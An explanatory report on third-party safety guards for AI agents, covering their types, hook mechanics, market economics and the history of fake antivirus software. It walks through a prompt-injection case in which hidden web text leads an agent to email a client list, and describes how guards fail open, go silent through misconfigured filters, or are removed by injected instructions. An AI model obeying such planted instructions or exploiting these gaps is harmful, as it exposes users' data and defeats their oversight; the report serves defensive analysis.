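# Can users judge third-party safety add-ons for AI agents?

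## What a guard add-on for an AI agent does and what it can reach

A guard is software, or sometimes only a page of written instructions, that a user adds to an AI agent to make the agent safer. It comes from a third party, such as a security company or a volunteer, rather than the firm that built the agent. Guards exist because AI systems now run commands, read files and send email as well as answer questions, so an agent that makes a mistake or is tricked can do damage directly.

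### Agents, tools and hidden instructions

An agent is an AI model that acts through tools. For example, an agent can open a user's mailbox, find an invoice and send it to an accountant, while a chatbot would only produce text about the invoice. The model writes out a request, known as a tool call, and an ordinary program around the model, called the harness, carries it out and returns the result. A tool call consists of the tool's name and its arguments, which for an email would be an address, some text and perhaps the location of a file to attach. The harness also enforces permissions by running a call at once, holding it until the user agrees, or refusing it. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses for programming work, and OpenClaw is an open-source harness that people run as a general assistant.

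Users can extend a harness with skills and plugins. A skill is a folder of plain-language instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent loads when a task calls for it. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and several dozen agent products have since adopted it, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Li, Wu and colleagues also note that a single approval gives a skill lasting authority, and that in Claude Code its scripts can run with all the user's rights on the machine. A plugin is an installable package that can add code, skills and automatic checks to the harness. The ChatGPT plugins of 2023 and 2024, by contrast, ran on their providers' servers and put no code on the user's computer. Agents use many tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting AI programs to outside services.

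Vendors most often advertise guards as protection against prompt injection. AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), a draft from an industry body whose members include security vendors and test laboratories, defines it as an attempt to manipulate an agent through instructions placed in anything the agent takes in. An attacker can put the instructions in a web page, an email or a calendar invitation, and can hide them from human readers as off-screen text or as a comment in the page's code. For example, an agent summarising an inbox may read an email that tells it to forward last year's tax return. Attackers can also put instructions in tool descriptions. Sugue (2026), in *Bitdefender launches AI Guardian beta for Mac agents*, cites research in which more than 1,300 such attempts against 20 leading agents succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. Bitdefender, which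 sells a guard, chose the figure for its launch, though it credits the research to independent testers.

### Four types of guard

The simplest guard is a skill. One example is AgentGuard from GoPlus, a company known for blockchain security. Its text describes the model as a security auditor and provides commands for scanning other skills, checking credentials and blocking dangerous actions. Installation takes one line, and anyone can revise the rules by editing the text. But the rules work only as far as the model understands and follows them. *ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of protections for OpenClaw, ranks this type lowest for safety, partly because an attacker can instruct the agent to remove its safety skills.

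The harness runs a checking plugin's code before each tool call, and that code can block the call regardless of the model's output. Liu and colleagues rate plugins as safer than instructions and say they need fewer resources to run, but they note that such a plugin fits only one harness and catches only the patterns its programmers foresaw. They prefer a variant they call a watcher, a separate agent that follows the session from outside and would be harder for a manipulated agent to switch off. Liu and colleagues designed the system whose parts they are ranking.

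A gateway sits between the harness and the tools. The agent connects to the gateway instead of the mail service, and the gateway passes on the calls its rules permit. Most buyers are companies, which can put many agents behind one gateway. According to the Agent Security Index, an online directory of such products, Fortinet's FortiAIGate filters prompts, outputs and MCP tool calls and sets spending limits for each team. A gateway can't inspect or block actions that don't pass through it. For example, an MCP gateway can't stop the harness from deleting a folder with a command on the user's own machine.

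Scanners run before installation. OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) runs scanners from NVIDIA and Cisco over a folder of skills and passes their findings to another program, which judges them. HOL, which makes the open-source guard HOL Guard, describes a scan as evidence about an artifact at one point in time, not a certificate of how it will behave later. For example, a skill can fetch new code after it has passed a scan.

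Many products mix these types, and the protection offered under one name can vary widely in strength. For example, Anthropic's *GoPlus AgentGuard* (2026), an entry in the directory of add-ons for Claude, describes AgentGuard as seven MCP tools, including one that scans a skill and one that returns a verdict on a proposed action. In that form, the guard checks an action only if the model or another add-on calls it.

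### One email through a checking plugin

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's web page. Hidden text on the page tells the agent to email the user's client list to an outside address. The model follows the instruction and issues a tool call with the address, a short message and the path of the file "clients.xlsx".

Before running the call, the harness looks for registered checks, called hooks. In Claude Code, each hook has a filter that names the tools it applies to, and a mistake in the filter produces no warning. An email tool provided through MCP has a name that combines the server's name and the tool's. Anthropic warns that a filter containing only the server's name matches no tool. The guard would then never start, and the email would go on to the ordinary permission check as if the user had not installed the guard.

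If the filter matches, the guard receives a short structured record. According to OpenClaw's *Tool call policy hooks*, this record contains the tool's name and arguments and, where the harness has them, identifiers for the session and the person whose message started the work. The record includes the address and the file path but not the spreadsheet's contents, so the guard has to open the file to check whether it is sensitive. The guard also cannot tell from the call alone whether the user asked for the email, and an accountant's address looks much like a thief's. AMTSO says that attacks on agents often look harmless at any one step and that their purpose shows only when someone views the prompts, retrieved content and tool calls together. To judge well, a guard therefore needs the conversation as well as the call.

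The decision can happen on the user's machine or elsewhere. Claude Code can hand the record to a local program or send it to a web address, which may belong to the guard's vendor. GuardClaw's *Supported Agents* describes a small guard that scores calls on a server running on the user's computer. Bitdefender's product analyses prompts on the device but uses the company's cloud for some checks, such as the reputation of a web address. ClawHub, a store for OpenClaw add-ons, lists another guard that sends the context of tool calls to whichever language-model provider the user has configured. When the decision is made remotely, the recipient, file path and message text leave the user's machine before the email is approved or blocked.

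The guard then returns its verdict. In Claude Code, a hook can allow the call, deny it, or have the harness ask the user. If the hook returns nothing, the call continues to the normal permission check. If it denies the call, the email isn't sent and the model receives the reason. OpenClaw also lets a plugin rewrite the arguments, so a guard could remove the attachment and let the email go out. Once a plugin has asked for approval, OpenClaw freezes the arguments so that another plugin can't change the address after the user has approved it.

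Products differ in how they use these options. Pogorelec's *HOL Guard* (2026) describes a tool that pauses a risky action and asks the user first. In HOL's manual, *Guard get started*, the default is instead to deny the action without a prompt, tell the agent why and how it might continue, and file the denial in an inbox. Users who want to be asked must change a setting. Silent denials avoid interrupting people, but anyone who never opens the inbox won't know that something tried to take the client list.

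Last, the guard may break because its program crashes or the vendor's server doesn't answer. A guard is fail-open if the action then goes ahead and fail-closed if the action stops. Claude Code fails open in most such cases, and Anthropic tells developers not to rely on a stalled hook to block an action. Even a hook that ends with exit code 1, the conventional signal for failure on Unix systems, does not by itself stop the call. A notice appears in the transcript, and the email goes out unless the ordinary permission check stops the call. In recent versions, developers can reverse this with a setting. On Windows, some hooks that do block on failure stop doing so once the user installs Git for Windows, a common programming tool unrelated to the guard.

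OpenClaw is stricter when a request for approval goes unanswered. Under OpenClaw's *plugin permission requests*, a plugin could once treat an unanswered request as consent, but OpenClaw has since removed that option and now refuses every request that times out. This rule does not help if the guard fails before it makes a request. ClawHub's *Agent Guard* (2026), the store's review of a plugin of that name, records that the plugin lets calls through whenever its helper program cannot run.

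Fail-closed also has a drawback, since an outage at the vendor would freeze the agent. As Pogorelec observes, people uninstall tools that interrupt them too often, so a seller has some reason to prefer fail-open. The two settings look identical to the user when nothing has failed.

### What each type can reach

| Type of guard | What it must be able to read | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a skill | Whatever the agent reads; bundled scripts can also read the user's files | Advise the model |
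| Checking plugin | Every matching tool call and its arguments, and often files and conversation too | Allow, ask or block; rewrite the call in some harnesses |
| Gateway | All calls and results that pass through it, often with the passwords or keys for the tools behind it | Forward or block |
| Scanner | The files of the skill or plugin under inspection | Warn before installation |

Only the scanner can work in a sealed-off sandbox, and ClawScan runs its scanners in one by default. Checking plugins usually run with the user's own account rights. According to ClawHub's May 2026 review, Agent Guard hooks every tool call and passes the text to a separately installed Python program. That program inherits OpenClaw's entire environment, a set of named values where developers commonly store passwords and access keys. The publisher states that the plugin makes no network calls, and ClawHub judged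 it benign. The reviewers added that if the Python program were untrustworthy, it could read any secrets in the environment. Claude Code also passes most of its environment to its hooks unless the user sets it to remove some values.

Broad access is therefore weak evidence of bad intent. When ClawHub examined a listing of GoPlus AgentGuard, it found code that accessed SSH keys, the files that let a person log in to other computers. It called this "proportionate for a scanner", though broader than the listing had declared. A legitimate guard has to access the places where secrets are stored in order to protect them, and one with a cloud service has a legitimate reason to send data out. A thief who controls such a product doesn't need to break in, because the user has already allowed it to read the keys and connect to a server, and will probably leave it running for months.

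Criminals already exploit hooks, the feature that checking plugins depend on. *AI Agents Targeted Through Malicious GitHub Repositories* (Anton-Aanei, 17 November 2026) describes malware that abuses the rules, hooks and configuration files of AI coding tools to run a concealed program and steal developers' credentials. Bitdefender's laboratory found 22 malicious links on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

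### The market in late 2026

The Agent Security Index listed 102 tools on 20 November 2026, of which 42 were open source and 28 had been bought by or were already part of a larger company. Of the 102, 45 are products for testing agents by attacking them, managing their identities or logging their actions, rather than guards. The other 57 filter text, control access to tools, scan add-ons or supervise agents across a company. Many of them are services for large organisations, from suppliers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The directory checks entries against vendors' own websites, so it shows what they offer. All 17 entries in its prompt-injection filter category carried the note "Lab: pending". Development of one of the 17, LLM Guard, had ended in July, and another had received no new code since January 2024.

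Individuals have fewer options. HOL Guard is free, and HOL earns money from optional cloud plans that start at $15 a month. According to its manual, Guard works with sixteen harnesses. It had passed 552,000 downloads when Pogorelec wrote about it in August 2026, and HOL now claims more than 2.5 million for Guard's packages. Download counts are a poor measure of use, since one person can download the program many times and delete it the same day.

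Bitdefender (2026), an established antivirus company, announced AI Guardian on 30 September, its third product of the year for agents. The free trial version runs on Mac computers and works with Claude Code and OpenClaw. GoPlus charges by use. Its free plan covers 100 protected actions a month, according to GoPlus, and a working agent can make that many tool calls in an afternoon. In its business plan, GoPlus treats every tool call that AgentGuard evaluates as a separate metered service and intends customers to pay through its own crypto token.

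All three sellers have aimed their guards at technical users. HOL Guard installs from a command line, and Sugue notes that Bitdefender built AI Guardian more for developers than for mainstream consumers. But agents are now reaching a wider public. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened Dots, personal agents that can send email and make purchases, to subscribers paying $20 a month. According to the broadcaster CNA, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its agent, Muse. Few of these users are likely to be programmers. Neither HOL nor Bitdefender lists Dots or Muse among the agents its guard supports, so these users may well turn for protection to sellers they know nothing about.

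### Can a buyer judge a guard by using it?

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which a buyer can judge before paying, as with the size of a table, from experience goods, such as a restaurant meal, which the buyer can judge only after trying them. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot establish even afterwards. Car repair is the usual example, because the driver seldom learns whether the replaced part had failed, even though the car runs again.

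A guard has some features of each. Users should be able to look up its price and supported harnesses before using it, but even this information can be inconsistent. HOL's manual includes the coding agent Devin in its table of supported harnesses, while according to its features page, Devin is not currently verified as supported. Once a guard is in use, users will soon notice if it slows the agent down or keeps blocking harmless work.

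Protection is harder to observe. If three months pass and no file goes missing, the guard may have stopped an attack, but it's also possible that nobody attacked or that the model refused on its own. A client list may also have leaked without anyone noticing yet. AMTSO tells testers to record a model's own refusals separately from a product's interventions, and to count a test case only if the harm occurs with the product switched off, but a user at home makes neither comparison.

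Pogorelec suggests reading a week of HOL Guard's local record before deciding whether the interruptions are worth it. This is a sensible way to find needless blocks, but it is less useful for finding missed attacks, because an attack that got past the guard appears in the record as another permitted action. Buyers also can't rely on other users' experience, because HOL collects no usage data by default. Its president, Michael Kantor, told Pogorelec that it has no defensible figure for how many people keep the guard on or loosen its settings.

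Developers can judge a guard better than most other buyers because they can read its code, if it is open source, or stage a harmless attack and watch what happens. These checks answer part of the question. Most other buyers can't tell, even after using a guard, whether it stops attacks or misuses the data it handles, so for them it is a credence good in the two respects that matter most. HOL's website shows its guard blocking a command that would erase an entire disk, but a fake guard could block the same command while copying the user's keys.

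## Four views on who should judge a guard

Writers on security software disagree about who should judge a guard if most buyers cannot tell whether it works or whether it steals from them. Some think buyers can judge for themselves if sellers are open with them. Others would leave the judgment to independent testers, or to the platform, meaning the company or project that runs the harness and its store. Still others advise against using third-party guards at all. Much of this argument began before AI agents, with antivirus programs, firewalls and encrypted memory sticks.

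### The buyer, with open code and plain disclosure

Buyers can learn something about a product without inspecting it themselves. Economists use the word signal for an observable fact that helps buyers tell good sellers from bad ones. Shostack, who has asked what signals might work for software security, describes a signal as a message that is easy for a high-quality seller to send and hard for anyone else. Published source code may qualify, since an honest seller loses little by publishing it and a thief would expose evidence of the theft. Schneier's *A Security Market for Lemons* (2007) is more pessimistic about buyers, but a reader named Don Marti commented there that software is seldom terrible if both its code and paid support have been available for some time.

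Another reader, John Neystadt, argued for relying on reputation. The seller of a used car makes one sale and disappears, but a software company hopes to sell the same customer the next version, so a bad product will cost it money. Schneier, a cryptographer, relies on reputation too. When a reader asked why he used an encryption program whose code he might never have audited, he said he knew and trusted some of the people who built it, but few buyers of a guard will know its programmers.

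Sellers also have a reason to volunteer the truth, as *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) explains, drawing on the economics literature. If buyers can verify a claim and publishing it costs nothing, the best seller will publish. The second-best must then publish too, or buyers will assume it is no better than the rest, and so on until only the worst sellers stay silent.

Erlei and colleagues also tested how people use such disclosures. Participants worked on three tasks over ten rounds, and in each round they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Some participants saw each system's accuracy score but not its data-quality score. This partial label helped them avoid poor systems enough to offset a doubling in their number, though it helped less when most systems were poor. Another group saw both scores in a pool with many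 poor systems. They avoided the poor ones but delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and did about 20% worse than if they had delegated every decision.

So a short, true label can help ordinary people choose. But the experimenters wrote the labels in this case. Sellers of guards write their own, and Erlei and colleagues note that real sellers tend to publish favourable results and hide the others.

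In *Defense-as-Skill*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) built their guard as an "installable, inspectable, and editable skill", partly because outside classifiers and hosted guard models are harder to examine. Someone who can't program could read its rules, but the model still has to follow them. Yang and colleagues had to add an explicit instruction for the agent to consult the guard before acting.

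Only the buyer can know what the buyer wants. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that the safety of an action often depends on facts missing from the user's request, and that a more capable model cannot supply them. A laboratory can measure how often a guard stops emails to strangers, but only the user knows that one of those strangers is the new accountant. This is a good argument for letting users set a guard's rules, but a weaker one for thinking they can judge whether the guard enforces them.

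### Why bad guards could drive out good ones

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) makes the main economic argument against relying on buyers, using second-hand cars as its example. The owner of a used car knows whether it is a lemon (American slang for a bad car) and the buyer doesn't, so good and bad cars must sell at the same price. That price reflects average quality, so it is too low for the owners of the best cars. They keep their cars, average quality falls, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw too.

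In Akerlof's formal example, car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. At any price *p* up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth *p* or less to them will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. Buyers value a car of that quality at three-quarters of *p*, so they refuse to pay *p*. No cars are sold, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

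The same reasoning applies to guards, here with simpler numbers. Suppose a sound guard costs 8 to supply and is worth 10 to the buyer, while a worthless one costs 1 and is worth 0. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay 10 multiplied by the fraction of guards that are sound.

| Share of guards that are sound | Price buyers will pay | Profit on a sound guard | Profit on a worthless guard |
|---|---|---|---|
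| 95% | 9.5 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| 80% | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| 70% | 7 | −1 | 6 |
| 5% | 0.5 | −7.5 | −0.5 |

Sellers of sound guards can stay in the market only while sound guards make up at least 80% of it. But a worthless guard always earns its seller 7 more than a sound one, so worthless guards keep entering and the sound share falls. Below 80%, sellers of sound guards lose money and leave, which lowers the share further. Below 10%, even sellers of worthless guards can't cover their costs. Sound guards end up unsold, even though buyers would pay up to 10 for one and sellers would supply it for 8.

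The threshold rises if bad guards do harm. If a fake guard steals access keys and costs the user 10, buyers will pay 8 only when at least 90% of guards are sound. If the theft costs 90, the share has to reach 98%. Free guards make things worse in another way, because a thief earns money from the stolen data without having to charge for the guard.

Schneier applied Akerlof's argument to computer security. Careful design and testing take time, so a less secure product reaches the market sooner, costs less and has more features. He counted more than a hundred competing firewalls in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and said the winners were the ones that were easy to set up and didn't annoy people. He admitted that he couldn't tell whether one company's encrypted memory stick was better than another's, because the makers listed the same encryption methods and made the same claims.

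Akerlof thought such markets could be helped by guarantees, which move the risk to the seller, and by brand names, which let disappointed customers retaliate by buying elsewhere. A reader of Schneier's essay suggested a $10,000 payment to anyone whose data was stolen from a supposedly secure memory stick. In the example above, suppose buyers pay 10 for any guard with such a guarantee. A sound seller can afford it if its expected payouts stay below 2 per guard, and a worthless seller is driven out if its expected payouts exceed 9. The guarantee would then separate the two without any inspection. But the buyer may never notice a theft, and would have to show that the guard should have stopped it. A fake vendor can also close its website before paying.

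### Independent testers

A buyer who can't judge a car can pay a mechanic to inspect it. Leichter (2007), in *interesting paper on the economics of security*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, quotes an objection to the lemons comparison, which is that used cars differ individually while copies of a security product do not. If that is right, it helps the case for testing, because every customer who installs a given version of a guard gets the same program, so one good inspection can serve them all. An inspection costing 5,000 would add 0.5 per copy across 10,000 customers, in a market where each sound guard creates a gain of 2. Geer (2007), replying under the same title, described eBay buyers who hired a mechanic near the car to check it before they paid. They knew neither the seller nor the mechanic and relied on endorsements and reputation. Geer called his account hearsay, except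 that a colleague said he had bought three cars that way.

Schneier gives the example of Secustick, a memory stick whose maker said that it erased its contents after several wrong passwords and that French intelligence had approved it. Tweakers.net, a technology website, examined it and found no erasing feature, a password check that was easy to bypass, and unencrypted data. None of these faults would have shown up in ordinary use. The stick then seems to have gone off sale.

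*SkillProbe* (2026) argues for certifying agent add-ons. Its audit of skills found that download numbers had little to do with security, and it recommends that marketplaces require a standard certificate covering several aspects of safety, to end "blind trust" in popularity. Research on other markets offers some support. Erlei and colleagues cite studies in which prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and sent customers to the cleaner ones. But public report cards in healthcare also led some providers to avoid risky patients, and most of the evidence comes from goods that customers can judge after using them.

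Schneier doubts that testing can cover the market. A firewall is hard to test well, unlike a simple product such as a memory stick, and by the time a laboratory finishes, the vendor has released another version. Reviewers also tend to focus on what is easy to measure, such as how much traffic a firewall can handle. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026), which applies Akerlof's model to directories of AI agents, adds that a provider can change an agent's underlying model without changing its description. A vendor could likewise change a guard that makes its decisions on the vendor's server, and customers would see no new version number. The sellers who seek certification may also be disproportionately the worse ones.

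Someone also has to pay for the tests. Readers of Schneier's essay asked why computer security had no equivalent of Underwriters' Laboratories, the American organisation that tests electrical goods, locks and safes. One reader answered that insurers support such testing because they pay when a product fails, and that computer security would not get it until insurance against computer crime was a large business. Another pointed out that software makers disclaim responsibility for lost data and so have little to insure.

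### The platform

Unlike a tester, a store can examine an add-on before anyone installs it, repeat the examination, and withdraw the add-on from every customer at once. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study that found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 31,132 skills, calls for mandatory scanning before publication and for manifests that declare what each skill may access. A vulnerability doesn't prove bad intent, but either could be a reason to keep a guard out of a store.

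OpenClaw describes such a system for its own store. When someone publishes a skill, the store packs its files into a bundle, computes a fingerprint and checks it against the records of VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. If VirusTotal has no verdict, the store uploads the bundle and a language model examines what the code does. The store approves skills that VirusTotal judges benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans every active skill daily, which a buyer or a magazine reviewer would be unlikely to do for even one guard.

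The platform can also search for dangerous combinations of skills, which only someone with the whole catalogue can do. For example, one skill might read private files and another might send messages, and each could pass inspection alone. *SkillProbe* maps pairs of skills that could form a harmful chain and found that such pairs connect a large part of the catalogue.

OpenClaw warns that "a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe", because a skill can give an agent harmful instructions in ordinary language without containing any known malware. It tells users to review the permissions a skill requests and to start with publishers they trust, so users still have to make part of the judgment themselves. A store can also check only what it distributes. HOL Guard, for example, can be installed from a command line, outside any agent's store.

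Akerlof raised a different worry, that institutions large enough to fix a lemons market concentrate power, "with ill consequences of their own". A platform that decides which guards may run could reject one that competes with its own product or exposes faults in its harness. Users would struggle to tell such a refusal from a sound security decision.

### Protection built into the harness

The advice to avoid third-party protection has a precedent in the dispute over antivirus software. In *Disable Your Antivirus Software (Except Microsoft's)*, O'Callahan (2017) told readers to uninstall third-party antivirus products. O'Callahan, a former employee of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, wrote that he had left long enough ago to say so safely. He saw "negligible evidence" that the major products improved security overall, and pointed to flaws that Google's Project Zero, a team of bug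 hunters, had found in them, which gave attackers new ways into the computer.

O'Callahan's other complaint was that antivirus programs weakened the software around them. Firefox used a defence called address space layout randomisation, which puts a program's code at unpredictable places in memory so that attackers can't find it. Many antivirus products broke this defence by inserting their own code, which didn't use it, into Firefox. They also blocked Firefox's security updates several times. Justin Schuh, a Google engineer who worked on the Chrome browser, had made a similar point about products that get in other developers' way. Users tended to blame the browser for the faults, and browser makers kept quiet because they needed the antivirus companies' help to fix them.

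The exception for Microsoft matters because a Windows user already depends on Microsoft for the operating system, so Microsoft's antivirus adds code but no new company to trust. O'Callahan also accepted that people on old versions of Windows might benefit slightly from a third-party product. Pilz (2017), in *The Living Dead Anti-Virus*, replied that the criticisms were true of some vendors but not all. Pilz knew the products well as a former director of testing at AV-TEST, an antivirus laboratory, but he came from the industry being criticized. Cluley, in *No, disabling your anti-virus software does not make security sense*, also thought O'Callahan was rejecting good protection along with the bad.

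The programmer Simon Willison, the best-known sceptic of guards for agents, writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he is "deeply suspicious" of products sold as guardrails, whose vendors often promise to catch 95% of attacks. He calls 95% a failing grade in web security, since attackers can keep trying. If a guard stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. If the guard stops 99%, the attacker needs about 100 attempts for the same chance. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they may need fewer.

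Willison (2025) instead argues that the only reliable defence is to remove one part of the "trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. He says the last is usually the easiest to remove. In the earlier example of the supplier's web page, an agent that can't email outside addresses while reading web pages can't send the client list to a thief, however persuasive the hidden text is. But it also can't send an invoice to the accountant, a task some users bought an agent to do.

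OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives another reason to doubt filters. In OpenAI's experience, the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks fraudsters play on people. A filter that searches for suspicious phrases will find little in a polite, plausible request. OpenAI makes a harness and has a commercial interest in keeping protection inside it, but an outside guard faces the same difficulty.

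Most agents already have some protection built in. Wang and colleagues used public documents to survey 21 agent systems in commercial or public use up to April 2026. Sixteen let people limit what the agent can access, 15 ask for approval during a task and 14 enforce written rules. None relies on a language model alone to decide whether an action matches the user's intent. A rule that permits reading only in one project folder is quick to check and needs no interpretation. A guard that uses a language model to judge each action can be misled by the same hidden instructions as the agent it protects.

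Wang and colleagues don't conclude that built-in protection is good enough, though. A single programming task can produce dozens of requests for approval, and people stop reading them. Clicking "always allow" gives an agent more permissions, and they found only two systems with any way to take them back. Ordinary users mostly write their rules in plain language and trust the model to obey them, while stricter kinds of rules require a developer or an administrator. Aider, one of the 21 systems, had no sandbox. The case against third-party guards is therefore much stronger for some harnesses than for others.

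### When the seller does not know either

Akerlof's argument assumes that the seller knows which products are bad. Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, sorts markets by who has enough information to judge the product, and argues that in security neither the buyer nor the seller does.

| | Buyer knows | Buyer doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller knows** | Efficient market | Lemons, such as used cars |
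| **Seller doesn't know** | "Limes", such as insurance | Silver bullets, such as security |

Insurance customers know more about their own risks than the company does, which is the reverse of the used-car market, where sellers know more than buyers. In software, a silver bullet is a product that people claim is effective without good grounds.

Grigg's example is a burglar alarm. Its maker can check that it switches on and beeps but has no good way to check that it reduces burglaries. Hiring a burglar would test it against one person's methods, and the next burglar will look for whatever gap remains. Unlike a storm, an attacker studies a defence first, so past results are a poor guide. Attackers move to methods outside whatever the standard test covers, so Grigg thinks Underwriters' Laboratories is a bad model for security.

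In his formula for the value of a security product, an attack costs *C* on average and happens with probability *p*, so the expected loss is *Cp*. If the product cuts the cost of an attack by a fraction *S* and its probability by a fraction *s*, its benefit is *Cp*(*S* + *s* − *sS*). For example, a user who faces a 2% chance of losing 1,000 has an expected loss of 20. Suppose a guard only makes attacks less likely to succeed. If it halves the probability, it is worth 10, like the sound guard in the earlier example. If it cuts the probability by 30%, it is worth 6, which is less than the 8 it costs to supply. Even an honest vendor may not know which of these guards it is selling, because the reduction depends on what attackers do in the future.

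Remedies for a lemons market rely on sellers knowing how good their products are. A guarantee works because a seller that knows its product is bad expects to pay out, and so is less willing to offer one. If sellers are ignorant too, a vendor that sincerely overrates its guard will offer a guarantee as readily as one with a good guard, and neither knows whether it will have to pay. Compulsory disclosure would reveal only what the vendor believes. A seal could show that the vendor followed accepted practice, but Grigg argues that accepted practice may have little to do with security. Buyers choose what their peers choose because it protects them from blame after a breach, and a company that chooses differently risks taking the blame alone. The whole group can then settle on a poor product and stay with it.

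Grigg wants institutions that produce information nobody yet has. He favours research into better measures of security, laws that make companies report breaches, payments to people who find flaws, and less secrecy about attacks. He credits a California law on stolen personal data with making firms disclose breaches they had previously hidden. People can also learn more from frequent failures than from rare ones. The card network Visa suffers many frauds a year, learns from them and survives, whereas Barings, a British bank, seemed secure until a single breach destroyed it. Like Barings, a single user of a guard sees too few attacks to learn from. Thousands of users who pooled their records could learn much more, but they would have to share data about what their agents do. HOL collects no usage data by default, which protects privacy but gives up this knowledge.

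Grigg describes his evidence about sellers as anecdotal. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) cites a survey, commissioned by Microsoft and the security company RSA, in which nearly every firm rated its defences as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. The survey supports the claim that buyers don't know how well their defences work, but it provides little evidence about sellers, and the article concedes that the survey does not settle the dispute.

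Both models seem to fit guards, but in different ways. Akerlof's applies to the vendor's honesty, since the vendor knows whether its guard copies access keys or sells what it collects, and an inspection or a legal penalty could reveal those facts. But the vendor may not know what share of future attacks the guard will stop, and Grigg's account fits that problem better. A guard can therefore pass a thorough check for theft and still offer little protection, even if nobody lied.

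### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to six questions, most of which evidence can help to answer.

1. Can ordinary buyers tell a real guard from a fake? If open code, disclosure and reputation don't let them do even this, the case for leaving the choice to buyers is weak.
2. Do honest guards stop attacks in everyday use, and would a user notice if they didn't? Grigg's argument implies that the vendor might not notice either.
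3. Does a guard create more risk than it removes? O'Callahan thought most antivirus products did, and the case for relying on the harness alone is strongest if guards do too.
4. Does a trustworthy guard stay trustworthy after an update, or after its owner sells it? If guards often change for the worse, a single inspection is worth little, whether a buyer or a laboratory carries it out.
5. Do independent tests, seals and legal certification tell buyers anything useful? Schneier's mechanic helps only if the mechanic is competent, up to date and willing to publish bad results.
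6. Do store reviews, badges and platform rules keep bad guards out? A platform has the power to remove a guard from sale, but it must first recognise that the guard is bad.

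## Can ordinary buyers tell real guards from fakes?

Fake antivirus software is the longest-documented case of people paying for protection that did not exist. It is also called scareware, because it frightens people into paying. Fraudsters were promoting it by 2003, and in 2025 the US government was still refunding people who had paid for a later version.

### The false scan

In *The Nocebo Effect on the Web*, Abu Rajab, Ballard and colleagues, who worked on detecting malicious websites at Google, studied the trade in fake antivirus software. In 2003, fraudsters exploited a flaw in a Microsoft messaging service to send people prompts to download these programs. Google's team first saw a website promoting one on 3 March 2007, through a simple alert that asked visitors to download it.

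By 2009 fake antivirus sites were far more convincing. A victim might click on a search result and see an imitation Windows XP window with a progress bar for a scan that wasn't running. Some sites detected the visitor's version of Windows and matched its appearance. A copy of a Windows security alert then listed several kinds of malware and offered a button to remove them. The button downloaded a program that repeated the warnings and urged the victim to buy the full version, and a payment page took the victim's card details.

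The infected files in these reports might not exist, or might be unable to run on the victim's computer. Many of the fakes also came with real malware, which stayed on the machine whether or not the victim paid.

Victims of fake antivirus software were, in a way, following good advice. Experts told everyone to install antivirus software, and Windows displayed a prominent warning when a computer had none.

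Abu Rajab and colleagues re-examined 240 million web pages that Google had checked between January 2009 and January 2010. They found 11,480 web domains distributing fake antivirus, which rose from 3% to 15% of all the malware Google discovered over the period. Google had licensed several genuine antivirus engines to examine suspicious pages, but the fraudsters became better at evading them. Detection rates reached 90% only after Google added its own method. A person can use clues that an antivirus engine doesn't, such as the fact that a web page can't scan a hard disk, but few people knew that.

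### Who paid and who complained

The best financial evidence comes from *The Underground Economy of Fake Antivirus Software* (Brett Stone-Gross and colleagues, 2011), which analysed data from the servers of three fake antivirus businesses. Together the businesses had taken more than $130 million. About one installation in fifty led to a sale.

That was enough to make the business very profitable. The journalist Brian Krebs worked through the sums with Damon McCoy, a researcher who studied the trade (Krebs on Security, 2011). A promoter could pay $75 to have the program installed on 1,000 computers. If 20 of the owners bought it and the promoter earned $25 from each sale, the $75 brought in $500. McCoy later cautioned in the comments that the one-in-fifty figure came from Stone-Gross's research and the fraudsters' own recruitment advertisements, and might not hold for installations bought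 in bulk.

Some of the 49 people in 50 who didn't pay may have believed the fake's warnings but had no credit card, or asked a relative to fix the computer. Some buyers may have known they were being cheated but given in to extortion, because the programs flooded the screen with alerts and took over the computer until the owner paid or worked out how to remove them.

Complaints are a poor measure too. In 2008 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against a group that included Innovative Marketing. The group placed advertisements on popular websites that appeared to scan visitors' computers and always reported dangerous files. More than a million people bought its software, for $40 to $60 each. About three thousand of them, or roughly 0.3%, complained to the FTC, according to the law firm Ifrah Law. Others may have complained to their banks. But a buyer who saw the warnings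 stop after paying had good reason to think the product had worked.

The fraudsters also gave refunds, partly to stay in business. When a cardholder disputes a payment, the bank can take the money back from the seller, and a seller with too many of these chargebacks risks losing its card account. Stone-Gross and colleagues found that the businesses watched their chargebacks and granted more refunds when the number rose. Refunds were also cheap, because few victims knew they had been cheated. If one buyer in twenty asks for the money back, a seller that refunds all of them still keeps an average of $47.50 from each $50 sale. A money-back guarantee therefore does little to separate honest guards from fakes, even though buyers might reasonably take it as a sign of honesty.

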